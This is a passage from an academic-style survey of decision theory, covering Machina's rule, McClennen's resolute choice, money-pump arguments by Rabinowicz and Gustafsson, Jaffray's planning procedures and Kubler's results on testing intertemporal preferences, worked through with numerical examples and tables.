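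In 1952, the year of his remark about wine and milk, Paul Samuelson rejected the other kind of dependence, which is between a lottery's prizes. In a passage that Lotito quotes, he wrote that combining each of two prizes with the same third prize should have no "contaminating" effects on how a person ranks the two. The cases differ because a person drinks both yesterday's wine and today's milk but gets only one of a lottery's prizes.

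A defender of Machina can answer that the past sometimes matters even when it has no effects. Craig Callender's diner, who doesn't want fish twice in a row, and the wife in David Velleman's example both care about a pattern. Perhaps the woman with the tickets does too.

It's hard to say what the woman's pattern would be. The diner's two helpings of fish are both part of the diner's life. The woman spent the morning with an 89% chance of winning $1 million from the low tickets, but that is part of her life whether or not she gambles now. She might say that ending with nothing would be more painful after such a good chance of a million. But then her disappointment is an effect of having had that chance and belongs in the description of the outcomes, so her choices may not violate state-separability.

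*Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes consequentialism as judging an act solely by its possible consequences, which seems like common sense for someone who wants only money. Her best argument for Machina's rule is that it protects her from sure losses. This gives her a reason to carry out her plan, but it doesn't explain why she should prefer the $1 million when she gets to the square. Whether she needs an explanation depends on whether she wants lotteries for their own sake, as *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues.

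### Choices she would have made on the other branch

Tickets 1 to 89 lead straight to a prize, so it's clear what the woman has forgone. Often the other branch would also have included a choice, and r then depends on what she would have chosen there. Wakker gives an example with a coin toss. On heads, a consumer can have an even chance of $112, an even chance of $100, or $40 for sure. On tails, she can have an even chance of $100 or $40 for sure. Using a version of rank-dependent utility with parameters estimated from experiments, Wakker scores her six plans as follows.

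| On heads | On tails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $112 | Even chance of $100 | 26.0 |
| $40 | $40 | 25.7 |
| Even chance of $112 | $40 | 25.6 |
| Even chance of $100 | Even chance of $100 | 24.2 |
| Even chance of $100 | $40 | 23.9 |
| $40 | Even chance of $100 | 23.9 |

She plans to gamble whether the coin lands heads or tails. It lands heads, and she takes the 50% chance of $112. How does she now rank the two options she didn't take?

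In the usual method, which Wakker calls *committed updating*, r is what she planned to do on tails, which was to gamble. The even chance of $100 then scores 24.2 and the $40 scores 23.9, so she prefers the gamble. Wakker instead proposes *strategic updating*, in which she combines each option with whatever would have gone best with it on tails. The $40 goes best with another $40, and that combination scores 25.7, so she prefers the $40.

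His reason is that her ranking of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Without the chance of $112, she would have planned to take $40 whether the coin landed heads or tails, and even under committed updating she would then prefer the $40 after heads. Adding the chance of $112 reverses her ranking of the other two options.

The two methods agree about which option is best, because both follow the plan that was best at the start. They disagree only about the other options. This could matter if the agent lost access to the $112 gamble after the coin had landed. She really would have gambled on tails, so committed updating seems to describe what she has forgone more accurately. Strategic updating better describes someone who never had the $112 gamble. Wakker allows that readers who find his method unattractive may treat this as a criticism of resolute choice, since his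 method follows from it.

Wakker also views the mother differently. He treats her announcement that heads means Abigail gets the treat as a commitment separate from her attitude to risk, which gives Abigail her claim to the treat. Without that commitment, strategic updating would make the mother indifferent between the children after heads, because she could equally well give the treat to Benjamin on heads and to Abigail on tails.

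### Planning one branch at a time

An expected-utility maximiser can solve a tree by backward induction (also called *dynamic programming*), taking each square separately. A γ-person generally can't, because her best choice on one branch may depend on what she would do on another. If a chance event can lead to ten squares with two options each, she may have to compare 1,024 plans, while the expected-utility maximiser makes ten separate comparisons.

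Gul and Lantto illustrate the problem with someone deciding how to get to work on Monday. She finds two plans equally good and better than any other. She could drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Dynamic programming works only if a plan to drive if it rains and walk if it's sunny would be just as good. Someone who cares how the rainy-day and sunny-day choices combine may think that plan worse.

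If a person is dynamically consistent, has continuous preferences, and likes better chances of better prizes, then dynamic programming works for her exactly when her preferences satisfy *betweenness*. This means that if she is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

This is weaker than independence, and it allows many of the choices that expected utility theory can't explain. But the woman who squares probabilities violates it. She finds an even chance of $5 million as good as about $417,000 for sure, scoring each at 0.25, but she scores a coin toss between the two at only 0.19. The mother violates it in the opposite direction, since she prefers a toss between the children to either result.

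Betweenness is also equivalent to a condition that Gul and Lantto call *weak consequentialism*. It applies when someone reaches a square where she can still get the lottery she ranked best at the start, and where she has no options that she lacked then. The condition requires that this lottery still be among the best for her. Gul and Lantto suggest that forgone risks might matter because missing a prize is disappointing or escaping a loss is a relief. She has no reason to feel either if she can still have what she most wanted and nothing better has turned up. The condition therefore seems a fair demand on someone who cares only about money. The mother violates it, because the even toss she ranked best is still available after heads and she no longer wants it.

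Wakker objects that a γ-person's decision today depends on everything that might have happened to her in the past but didn't. According to Wakker, Machina agrees that it does in a complete analysis, but says she can ignore forgone events from long ago if their influence on the distant future has faded.

In the habit formula, each new period of consumption reduces the weight of the older ones. Under Machina's rule, though, a prize forgone ten years ago enters the formula in the same way as one forgone ten minutes ago, so old risks can be ignored only if she never cared much how they combined with later ones. Her body carries no trace of the forgone prizes either, so she has to remember them. If she forgets what the low tickets would have paid, she will judge the gamble afresh, and the trader can pump her as he pumped the woman who forgot what she consumed at date 1.

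### What she believes after the news

An expected-utility maximiser who learns something can revise her probabilities by Bayes's rule and use the new ones for every decision. Under Machina's rule, this may be impossible when the probabilities are unknown.

Hill's investor judges each bet on the drug by its worst expected payoff. Suppose she learns that the drug doesn't perform badly. If both bets would have paid on "bad", she still counts that payment and still prefers the bet on "good". If neither would have paid, she still prefers the bet on "regular". The news is the same in both cases, but she bets as if "good" were more likely in the first and "regular" in the second, so no single set of revised probabilities explains both bets.

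Economists have proposed several ways to revise beliefs that aren't ordinary probabilities. Wakker notes that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler linked two of them to assumptions about forgone outcomes. Dempster–Shafer updating amounts to assuming that the forgone outcomes were better than those still possible, and a version of Bayes's rule to assuming that they were worse. The investor's two cases match these assumptions. Someone who always uses one method has a single set of revised beliefs, but she will break her plan whenever the outcomes she has actually forgone would have led her to a different choice.

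People who dislike unknown probabilities don't seem to follow Machina's rule often. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had people choose before and after a signal in a variation of Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment. Most people who didn't mind ambiguity satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Those who were averse to it mostly violated at least one, and they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency. This suggests that γ-people are not typical of those whose preferences violate expected utility theory, though it doesn't show that Machina's rule is unreasonable.

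### Building later preferences from earlier ones

Later work in mathematical finance has taken the same direction. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou 2021) mainly surveys work on sophisticated choosers, who treat their future selves as other players in a game. It also describes studies that start from a person's initial preferences and look for preferences to give her later selves, under which the plan that is best at the start stays best at every later time. She can then carry it out without a commitment device.

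*Mean–variance* is one of the criteria that He and Zhou list as causing inconsistency. An investor who uses it likes a high average and dislikes variance, the average squared distance from that average. Suppose she scores a plan by its average final wealth minus a tenth of its variance. A coin toss leaves her with 10 or 0, and she can then take a bet that wins 4 or loses 2 with equal probability.

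| When she bets | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Only after losing the toss | 5.5 | 24.75 | 3.03 |
| Only after winning the toss | 5.5 | 34.75 | 2.03 |
| Always | 6 | 34 | 2.6 |

Her best plan is to bet only if she loses the toss. But once the coin has landed, the bet adds 1 to her average payoff and 9 to the variance, which raises her score by 0.1. If she looks only ahead, she therefore bets even after winning, and breaks her plan. Under Machina's rule she would decline the bet after winning, because betting only after a loss scores 3.03 over the whole gamble, while betting either way scores 2.6.

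She can get the same result more simply if her later self scores each level of final wealth x by 2.1x − 0.1x² and maximises the expected score. After winning the toss, her expected score is 11 if she declines and 10.1 if she bets, so she declines. After losing it, her expected score is 0 if she declines and 1.1 if she bets, so she bets. She carries out her plan without considering what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

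Her later preferences still depend on the past. The 2.1 comes from the average of 5.5 that she expected under her plan before the toss, and a different opening gamble could have given her a different number. But she needs to remember only the 2.1, much as someone with a habit needs to know only its current level.

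## McClennen's account: resolute choice

On Machina's rule, the woman with the tickets no longer prefers the gamble once she reaches the square. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), gives her a different reason to turn it down. Before the draw, she decided to take the $1 million if the number was above 89. She takes it because of that decision, even if she would favor the gamble when comparing the two options afresh.

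### Four conditions on plans

Hammond derived the axioms of expected utility theory from premises about how people act in decision trees. McClennen split those premises into conditions that a person can accept or reject separately, and Lotito sets out four of these conditions. We can apply these four to the tree in which tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million if we add a clerk who will carry out any instructions the woman gives him before the draw.

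1. **Simple reduction.** If the clerk will make all her choices, she ranks plans by the chances they give her of each outcome. She tells him to take the $1 million, since the sure million scores 0.600 and the mixed gamble 0.592.
2. **Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence.** It makes no difference whether the clerk carries out the plan or she makes each choice herself when the time comes. So taking the $1 million is also her best plan without the clerk.
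3. **Dynamic consistency.** At any square, the options she finds acceptable are the ones that continue a plan she found acceptable at the start. So at the square she takes the $1 million.
4. **Separability.** At any square, the options she finds acceptable are the ones she would accept if the tree began there. The gamble on its own scores 0.826 and the $1 million 0.6, so she gambles.

Separability here is what we have called node-separability. McClennen proves that anyone who satisfies it and the other three conditions also satisfies the independence axiom, so someone who makes the Allais choices must violate at least one of the four.

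| | Tells the clerk to | Without him, plans to | At the square | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Take $1m | Take $1m | Gambles | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Take $1m | Gamble | Gambles | Coincidence |
| Resolute | Take $1m | Take $1m | Takes $1m | Separability |

McClennen counts the sophisticated woman as dynamically consistent, unlike Etchart-Vincent, because she never adopts a plan that she won't carry out.

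### What separability costs

McClennen rejects separability for practical reasons. He asks whether following a principle serves a person's own aims, and argues that people who insist on separability while keeping preferences like these do worse than they need to. The sophisticated woman pays $10,000 for a contract that holds her to her plan, and ends with $990,000 on every ticket. The resolute woman has the same preferences before the draw, pays nothing, and ends with $1 million on every ticket.

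A sophisticated chooser can also lose without buying a contract. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the others are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A woman who judges each bet by its worst expected payoff can bet now or wait for a coin toss. With a small bonus from Jaffray's example set at $1, her options are:

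- If she bets now, she gets $101 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. Otherwise she gets $1.
- If she waits and the coin lands heads, she can bet on red for $100 or nothing, or bet on black for $102 or $2.
- If she waits and the coin lands tails, she can bet on red for $100 or nothing, or bet on yellow for $102 or $2.

Betting now gives her a known ⅓ chance of the larger prize, because the coin is equally likely to assign her either of the uncertain colours. She values this bet at $34.33. After heads, there might be no black balls, so she values the bet on black at only $2 and the bet on red at $33.33. After tails, the same applies to yellow. She foresees that she would bet on red either way, so she bets now.

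But if she had waited and followed the plan of betting on black after heads and yellow after tails, as a resolute chooser does, she would have had exactly $1 more however the coin landed and whichever ball was drawn.

Someone who maximises expected utility wouldn't lose the dollar either. So the argument favours resoluteness over sophistication for people who will keep preferences of this kind, but it doesn't show that they should keep them.

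### One act with two explanations

Machina's γ-person and McClennen's resolute woman both take the $1 million at the square, but for different reasons. Suppose the clerk mistakenly hands each of them the gamble. The γ-person is annoyed, because she counts the forgone $1 million on the low tickets and still values the gamble below the $1 million she should have had. The resolute woman might be secretly pleased, because although she would have kept to her plan, she much prefers the gamble when she compares the two afresh.

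The resolute woman might be annoyed too, though. Rabinowicz reports in *Money Pump with Foresight* that, in McClennen's 1990 book, adopting a plan changes how a person evaluates her later options. If so, both women prefer the $1 million at the square, the γ-person because of the risk she has borne and the resolute woman because of her decision.

The two explanations differ when the woman is indifferent between her options. Suppose the sure amount at the square is $936,000 instead of $1 million. Before the draw, she is indifferent between taking it and gambling, and she decides more or less arbitrarily to take it. On Machina's rule she is still indifferent at the square, so she has no reason to prefer the option she chose earlier. McClennen's formal conditions also permit either option, but a resolute person does what she resolved to do, so she takes the $936,000.

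### A pump that foresight doesn't stop

McClennen thought that only short-sighted people fall for money pumps, because someone with cyclic preferences who reasons backwards will stop trading in time. Rabinowicz had argued the same in 1995, but two years later he found a pump that works on people who reason backwards.

We can describe it with the dean and the job candidate, who prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. There are three rounds, and this time, if she refuses an offer, the dean repeats it in the next round. So what she ends up with depends only on how many swaps she makes.

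| Swaps | Final contract |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, less one unit |
| 2 | B, less two units |
| 3 | A, less three units |

She prefers each of these results to the one in the row above. In the last round she will accept whatever swap the dean offers, because it moves her down one row. In the second round she knows this, so she accepts, because refusing would mean one fewer swap in total. The same reasoning applies in the first round. She makes all three swaps and ends with A less three units, as she knew from the start she would. Rabinowicz proves that this argument works for any number of rounds.

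The reasoning assumes that she would still trust herself to choose rationally at squares she could reach only by making a mistake. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson therefore prefers the version in which the dean asks for a payment up front.

A resolute candidate can escape the persistent dean if she can decide which of all the available options she wants. Her preferences between pairs of contracts don't determine this. Gustafsson describes one rule that rejects an option X if some other option is preferred both to X and to everything X is preferred to. This rule removes A less three units, because she prefers A both to that and to B, and leaves the other three options. She might then choose B less two units, which she gets by swapping twice and refusing the third swap.

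Rabinowicz calls such a cycle *benign*. If the cycle is *vicious*, she finds no option in the table acceptable, so she has no plan to keep to and resoluteness doesn't help. McClennen rules this out by assuming that any reasonable way of evaluating options leaves at least one acceptable. That seems a large assumption about someone who prefers C to A, B to C and A to B.

### The wise chooser

Rabinowicz agrees that resoluteness stops his pump when the cycle is benign, but he denies that rationality requires people to be resolute. He regards resoluteness as a kind of self-control, which people have in different degrees and usually more over short periods than long ones. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the person believes and values when she makes it. If she can't control what she will do next year, she has to take that into account, but her lack of control doesn't make today's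 decision irrational.

He compares her to a married couple with shared property. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. For a fee each time, a trader can give the wife C for A, the husband B for C, and the wife A for B. The couple end where they began, minus three fees, though neither has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational trade. The comparison fits the ticket woman and the potential addict, whose earlier and later preferences conflict, better than the candidate, whose preferences stay the same throughout.

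Rabinowicz also has an example about beliefs. A man thinks there is a one in five chance that brainwashing will lower his confidence in some claim to ½ by tomorrow. He thinks that if this happens, the claim will still be ¾ likely. A bookmaker sells him two bets that he considers fair:

- For 1 unit, he gets 5 if his confidence falls to ½.
- For 15 units, he gets 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if his confidence doesn't fall.

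If his confidence falls, the bookmaker buys back the larger bet for 10 units, which the man will then think is a fair price. He loses 1 unit either way. If his confidence holds, he loses the smaller bet, and if it falls, he gains 4 units on that bet and loses 5 on the larger one. Foreseeing this may not save him if the bookmaker will offer tomorrow's terms whatever he does today. Yet it seems reasonable to distrust an opinion one will get from brainwashing, so being open to exploitation doesn't always show that a person is irrational. Rabinowicz grants that the candidate is in a weaker position than this man, since she doesn't expect her later preferences to be any worse than her present ones.

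He places a *wise* chooser between the sophisticated and resolute ones. She considers every plan, sets aside those she doesn't expect to carry out even if she adopts them, and picks the best of the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at each square from what she will prefer there, while the wise chooser also considers whether having adopted a plan will affect what she does.

Suppose the ticket woman can keep a resolution for an hour but not for a year. If the draw is an hour away, she should resolve to take the $1 million and refuse the $10,000 contract. If it is a year away, she should expect to gamble, and so should buy the contract. Her attitudes to risk and money are the same in both cases. To choose well, she needs to know how good she is at keeping resolutions, which people often overestimate.

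### Obeying a plan she would no longer choose

Even if the woman can keep to her plan, she needs a reason to do so at the square, when the gamble looks better to her. Her defender can answer that without the plan she would have faced the mixed gamble or paid for a contract, and she ranks both below what the plan gives her. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the draw but no longer is. She is now choosing between the $1 million and a gamble, not between the $1 million and what she would have had without the plan. He thinks it irrational to choose against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about.

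According to this reply, she should choose by her preference between the two remaining options, considered by themselves. That is very close to node-separability, which Gustafsson assumes for most of the book and then defends by rejecting each of six ways to be resolute. McClennen's supporters can fairly complain that the objection to acting against one's present preference already relies on something like the disputed principle.

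McClennen wasn't sure how resoluteness works. According to Rabinowicz, by 1997 McClennen thought that a plan might change the person's preferences or make it impossible for her to deviate, or that she might follow it because of a second-order preference for being steadfast. He expected the right account to combine these ideas, but admitted he hadn't found a version that fully satisfied him. Gustafsson objects to all three ideas.

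The idea that the woman can't deviate from her plan is the least plausible, since nothing stops her from taking the gamble. If adopting a plan did make her unable to deviate, then binding herself in this way would be an extra option at the start, and the tree would have to include it. Rabinowicz considers a similar complaint, that choosing a whole plan should count as a separate move at the first square. He answers that a resolute person makes a new decision at every square and could always depart from the plan. This is a good answer, but anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that she can't deviate.

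If she values steadfastness, then "$1 million, having kept to my plan" is a different outcome from $1 million, and she may prefer it to the gamble. Gustafsson argues that once her reasons for making a decision no longer apply, the bare fact of having made it gives her no reason to stick to it. Deciding on Monday to have curry on Tuesday does not make Tuesday's curry any better, though eating curry on Monday does make it less appealing to the curry eater.

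Still, some people take pride in keeping their resolutions, and this doesn't seem sillier than Callender's diner caring about the pattern of her meals. But a woman who takes pride in this no longer cares only about money. Her choices may then be state-separable, in which case she would not need McClennen's defence.

Gustafsson also considers a weaker policy, under which a person keeps to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This could protect someone who can't compare two options and might otherwise switch from one to a worse version of the other. It doesn't help the ticket woman if she prefers the gamble at the square.

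### A change of preference under another name

On the account in McClennen's 1990 book, adopting the plan makes her prefer the $1 million at the square. Gustafsson thinks McClennen concedes the argument by saying this. If she has to replace her preferences to avoid exploitation, something was presumably wrong with her original ones.

In the ticket tree this seems too quick. She still makes both of Allais's choices before the draw, and she has changed only how she ranks two options after it. But another of Gustafsson's pumps puts more pressure on her. Suppose that a coin toss comes first. Heads gives her the mixed gamble, and tails gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. After the toss, but before the draw, a trader makes one of two offers, each for a fee of $1,000:

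- After heads, he offers the sure million in exchange for the mixed gamble.
- After tails, he offers a 10% chance of $5 million in exchange for the 11% chance of $1 million.

If she follows Allais's choices, she accepts in both cases. Before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $5 million and a 50% chance of $1 million whether she plans to refuse both offers or accept both. If she accepts both, she pays $1,000 for chances she already had. If she foresees this, she will pay $500 in advance to make the trader go away, although she could keep her chances for free by refusing both offers.

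A resolute woman doesn't pay the $500. Her best plan is to accept after heads and refuse after tails, which scores 0.1846, compared with 0.1825 for refusing in both cases. This plan costs her $1,000 if the coin lands heads, but it improves her overall chance of winning something, so the trader hasn't pumped her.

After tails, however, she has to turn down a 10% chance of $5 million and keep an 11% chance of $1 million, which is the opposite of one of Allais's choices. If the plan works by changing her preferences, it reverses one of the preferences that resoluteness was supposed to let her keep.

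McClennen could accept this and say that she keeps the ranking of whole lotteries she had before the coin toss. But then it matters a great deal which moment counts as the start, because adding an earlier coin toss can reverse what she should do with the same tickets.

### Whether gambles are among her ends

Gustafsson's complaint that a resolute person acts against her preference assumes that her preferences between gambles have authority over her. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that whether they do depends on whether her ends include gambles or only outcomes. This creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks that instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to one's ends, requires separable preferences. If her ends include gambles, her changing choices needn't be a failure, and if they include only outcomes, she can avoid the sure loss by acting against her preference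 at the square.

Saying that gambles are among her ends makes it much harder to criticize choices as instrumentally irrational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* gives the example of someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. He could add more candy at no cost, but only if the friend on his left wins. He may decline because he wants their prospects to be equal, even though adding it would make one outcome better and the other no worse. If attitudes like this are ends, we can't call him instrumentally irrational. For the same reason, we can't say that of a woman who pays to have less money on every ticket. Most people who defend Allais's choices don't want to accept that conclusion.

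They could insist that nobody should choose something worse in every event, whatever her ends are. Paying the $10,000 would then be a mistake even if gambles were among her ends. But this requirement goes beyond taking good means to one's ends, and a supporter of expected utility theory could add independence in the same way. The first half of the dilemma therefore holds only for people who want to derive everything from instrumental rationality.

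She might also care both about the gambles she faced at the start and about those she can still get. These concerns conflict at the square, so she needs some compromise between them, but she can reach one without changing either preference.

The alternative, that only outcomes are her ends, leaves her considerable but not complete freedom about risk. The creature that wants only cookies normally shouldn't give up 99 of them for an even chance of 100. Taking $1 million instead of a 10/11 chance of $5 million is cautious but not absurd, so the resolute woman does nothing irrational at the square.

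But the same freedom weakens the authority of her plan. If her preference for the gamble doesn't bind her at the square, it's hard to see why her earlier preference for the sure million should bind her before the draw. She could refuse the $10,000 contract and then gamble. She would end with the mixed gamble, which she ranked below the contract, but no other plan would have given her more money on every ticket. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* accepts this as another way to avoid the sure loss. So if her only ends are outcomes, she is permitted to be resolute but not required to be. McClennen's argument then still rules out paying for the contract, but it doesn't determine which gamble she should take.

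This defence also doesn't extend to temptation. When the potential addict wants another drink, her preference concerns an outcome, so stopping would mean acting against the ends she has at that moment. Most people take being resolute to mean resisting temptation, but resoluteness is easier to defend for someone who changes her mind about a gamble.

### Selves who cooperate

McClennen describes resoluteness as cooperation between a person's present and later selves, in which the first self needn't always get her way. Rabinowicz notes that McClennen wanted the plan to be a fair compromise between the selves who have to carry it out. The man with the bookmaker might therefore take only the small bet on whether his confidence will fall. He considers that bet fair today and his later self would not object to it, but the two selves disagree about the other trades.

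Jaffray turns this idea into procedures a computer could use to advise people. Each self judges her options by looking only ahead, but the selves share the aim of avoiding *dominated* plans. A plan is dominated if another available plan does at least as well in every event and better in at least one.

In the simplest procedure, which Jaffray calls *justifiable choice*, each self considers only steps that belong to at least one undominated plan, and reasons backwards through those. In the urn example, betting now is dominated, so she rules it out. She waits and then bets on red whichever way the coin lands. That plan is undominated, but at the start she values it at only $33.33, compared with $34.33 for betting now. So she avoids a dominated plan by taking one that she ranks even lower. She values the resolute plan at $35.33, more than either of the others.

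Jaffray shows that someone who follows this procedure is safe from money pumps and never pays to avoid information. But she can still end up with a dominated plan, because steps that are justifiable one at a time may not be justifiable together. His proof uses a complicated example, but we can get the same result by extending the urn example. Suppose that if she bets now, someone tosses a second coin. After either result, she may exchange her bet for one that pays $102 if the ball is black and $2 otherwise.

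She never wants to make the exchange, because there may be no black balls. But a plan to exchange after heads and not after tails is undominated, and so is the reverse plan. Betting now, keeping the bet after heads, and keeping it after tails are therefore each part of some undominated plan, so she rules out none of them. She bets, keeps the bet however the coin lands, and is again certain to end with $1 less than she could have had.

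To prevent this, Jaffray has the selves choose among complete plans. A computer assigns made-up probabilities to the events and uses backward induction to quickly find the plan with the highest average payoff. It repeats this with many different probabilities, and every plan it finds is undominated. The selves then work back from the end of the tree. Each picks the option she likes best among those that fit with the other selves' choices as part of a single one of these plans. Later selves still have some influence over the result, but the selves can't combine parts of several good plans into a dominated one. In 2006 Jaffray and Thomas Nielsen published a further algorithm for resolute choosers.

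Jaffray doubts that people will always cooperate this much, so he also considers selves who will accept an option only if, by their own estimate, it is not too much worse than the best one they could get. In the original example with the urn, the resolute plan requires the woman to bet on black after heads. At that point she values the bet on black at $2 and the bet on red at $33.33. If she is willing to give up at most $5 for the sake of the plan, she will refuse, and her earlier self will have to find another plan. If every plan on the list requires at least one self to give up too much, the procedure fails.

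## Whether these accounts carry over from familiar to unfamiliar settings

Jaffray's procedures, Machina's rule and McClennen's plans all require a list of every choice and chance event, and people often don't have one. A woman who moves abroad, or whose employer unexpectedly offers her a different job, has to choose between options she never listed.

A theory can help a woman decide what to do in an unfamiliar setting, given her past and her preferences, without helping someone who has watched her choose in familiar settings predict what she will do, or the reverse. For example, Machina's rule may make the choice clear to her if she remembers the risks she has borne, while an observer who never learned about those risks can't tell what she will do.

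### From one past to another

If a woman's preferences over future consumption are separable from her past consumption, an observer who sees how she chooses after one past can predict how she would choose between the same options after any other. If her preferences are represented by c₁c₂ + c₂c₃, that prediction may be wrong, because her choice between consuming 6 then 3 at dates 2 and 3, or 8 then 2, depends on what she consumed at date 1.

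Separability also reduces how much he has to learn. The table shows how many values he may need to rank all her histories when consumption at each date can take ten levels.

| The value of a date depends on | Three dates | Ten dates |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption at that date | 30 | 100 |
| Consumption at that date and the one before | 200 | 900 |
| The whole history | 1,000 | 10 billion |

(Choosing a zero for each date and a common unit reduces the 30 to 26 without affecting the ranking.) Nobody will ever watch a person make enough choices to fill in the bottom row for ten dates.

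In the middle row, however, an observer can generalise without separability if he assumes something else. Suppose he knows that a woman follows the habit formula with square roots from the earlier example, but doesn't know a, the strength of her habits. If he learns her rate of exchange between dates 2 and 3 after she consumed 4 at date 1, he can work out that a is ½ and that the rate would have risen from 0.5 to 1.5 if she had consumed 10. An observer who assumed additive preferences would again predict 0.5.

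Both observers rely on an assumption that they can't check by seeing what the curry eater chooses after only one history of meals. They also have to decide what counts as consuming the same thing again. If she moves to a town where the only restaurant is Thai, they can't tell from her habits at home, however long they watched, whether she will want a red curry the night after a green one.

### What a lifetime of shopping can't show

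Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, gives a reason to doubt that a long enough record would make such assumptions unnecessary. He imagines an economist who sees everything a household earns, buys and saves over its lifetime, and every price it faces. The household has Kreps–Porteus preferences, and combines current consumption with expected future utility in the same way at every date. Its preferences over future consumption are therefore separable from its past consumption, and it is dynamically consistent.

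Kubler proves that without uncertainty, any record satisfies these seemingly strong restrictions, as long as the prices allow no arbitrage, the household always consumes something, and it doesn't save beyond its last date.

Suppose tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1 in the first year, and a household buys 4 units of tea and 1 of coffee. In the second year the prices are swapped, and it buys 1 unit of tea and 4 of coffee. Each year it spends 9, when it could have bought the other year's basket for 6. A household with a fixed taste for tea and coffee wouldn't do this. This household would have to prefer the first basket in the first year and the second basket in the second.

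Under Kreps–Porteus preferences, how much a household likes tea compared with coffee may depend on how good a future it expects. The household faces a different future each year, so an economist never sees it choose twice with the same prospects.

Kubler rules out this pattern by adding *weak separability*, the assumption that the household ranks today's baskets the same way whatever future it expects. Its purchases must then satisfy a version of the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids reversals like the one with tea and coffee, as well as longer cycles. If there is only one good, the condition adds nothing, because the household already prefers more of that good to less. Any record of saving and total spending then still fits the theory.

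A theory that fits every possible record of purchases also fits every continuation of a record, so it doesn't help with prediction. After watching the household for thirty years, an economist who assumes only Kreps–Porteus preferences can't exclude anything it might buy in the thirty-first. If she also assumes weak separability, she can at least exclude baskets that would reverse an earlier choice.

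Kubler also considers present bias, in a model where people can save only from one date to the next and so have no long-term contracts to regret and undo. For any purchases that a present-biased person makes in this model, some Kreps–Porteus preference would lead to the same purchases, and someone with that preference never changes her mind. Kubler concludes that such market choices can't prove that a person is inconsistent over time, but allows that experiments, or people's use of commitment devices, might provide better evidence.

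Uncertainty makes the preferences slightly easier to test. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at the last date, and a unit of consumption in the first costs more today than a unit in the second. A household that dislikes risk then shouldn't arrange to consume more in the first. But this test works only if the economist observes the end of the household's planning horizon. She also sees only one of the lives the household might have led, so she has to infer the others.

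Kubler suggests studying many people and assuming that similar ones have identical preferences. Researchers would then be assuming that evidence about one person applies to another, rather than that evidence from one date applies to another.

### An option nobody mentioned

To see what the theories advise in a new setting, consider the woman with the tickets again, in the tree where tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million. She planned to take the $1 million if the number was above 89, and it is. The organiser now tells her about a third option. It gives her a 70% chance of $5 million, a 29% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With the same utilities and squared probabilities as before, her scores are:

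| Option | Judged afresh | Judged with tickets 1 to 89 included |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Old gamble | 0.826 | 0.592 |
| New gamble | 0.784 | 0.601 |

If she judges her options afresh, she takes the old gamble. If she replans, by asking what she would have planned had she known about all three options before the draw, she takes the new gamble. If she extends her old plan, she takes the $1 million, as she had decided to do.

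Machina's rule naturally goes with replanning, since it ranks options by how they fit into the whole draw. It's less clear what McClennen's account recommends, because the agent had decided between only two options. She may have resolved to take the $1 million, to avoid any risk of leaving with nothing, or to do whatever ranked highest by her preferences before the draw. Either of the first two would make her refuse the new gamble, and the last would make her accept it. Until the organiser spoke, all three resolutions required the same act, so she had no reason to consider which one she had made.

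Replanning seems the most sensible response, since she would presumably have wanted to hear about the new gamble earlier. Replanning also doesn't let her drop a plan whenever something trivial changes. Suppose the organiser only adds a glass of champagne to the old gamble. She reconsiders, but if she values champagne very little, the gamble still ranks below the $1 million once she counts the low tickets. If she instead judged her options afresh after every surprise, the champagne would be enough for her to abandon her plan.

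### Which risks to count

To replan, the woman needs to know where her decision tree began, because adding a risk before the draw can change what she should do with the same tickets, as in Gustafsson's example with the extra coin toss. A textbook author chooses where the tree starts, but in life the starting point may be unclear. If a friend who gave her the ticket nearly bought her a book instead, it isn't obvious whether she should count the chance that he would have bought the book.

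An option she never thought of raises a further problem, because she never gave a probability to reaching it. Suppose a stranger offers her the choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She might apply Machina's rule with a tiny probability of meeting him. But the answer then depends on what she would have had if she hadn't met him. If it was $1 million, she takes the sure $1 million whenever the chance of meeting him was below about 32%. If it was nothing, she gambles whatever the chance was. When the offer comes from a stranger in the street, what she would have had is the rest of her life as she had expected it to go.

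Unforeseen offers can also remove the protection that Machina's rule provides. Suppose the mother with one treat and two children, who likes even chances best, believes that she has to name the recipient in advance and can't toss a coin. She has put Abigail's name on the treat, but Benjamin is slightly hungrier, so she pays a shopkeeper one cent to change the name to his.

The shopkeeper then tosses a coin for his own reasons. It lands heads, and he offers to change the name back for another cent. The mother didn't expect this offer and assumes Benjamin would have kept the treat on tails. She thinks that if she gives it to Abigail now, each child will have had an even chance, so she pays. But the shopkeeper would have made the same offer on tails, and she would have accepted it for the same reason. Abigail gets the treat either way, as she would have without the trades, and the mother is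 two cents poorer.

If the mother had known that he would make the offer whether the coin landed heads or tails, she could have planned to accept it after only one of those results. She would then have got the even chance she paid for. She could also have ignored the coin because it had nothing to do with the treat. But Machina's rule, applied strictly, requires her to count every risk she has borne, so if she leaves some out, she needs another rule for deciding which ones.

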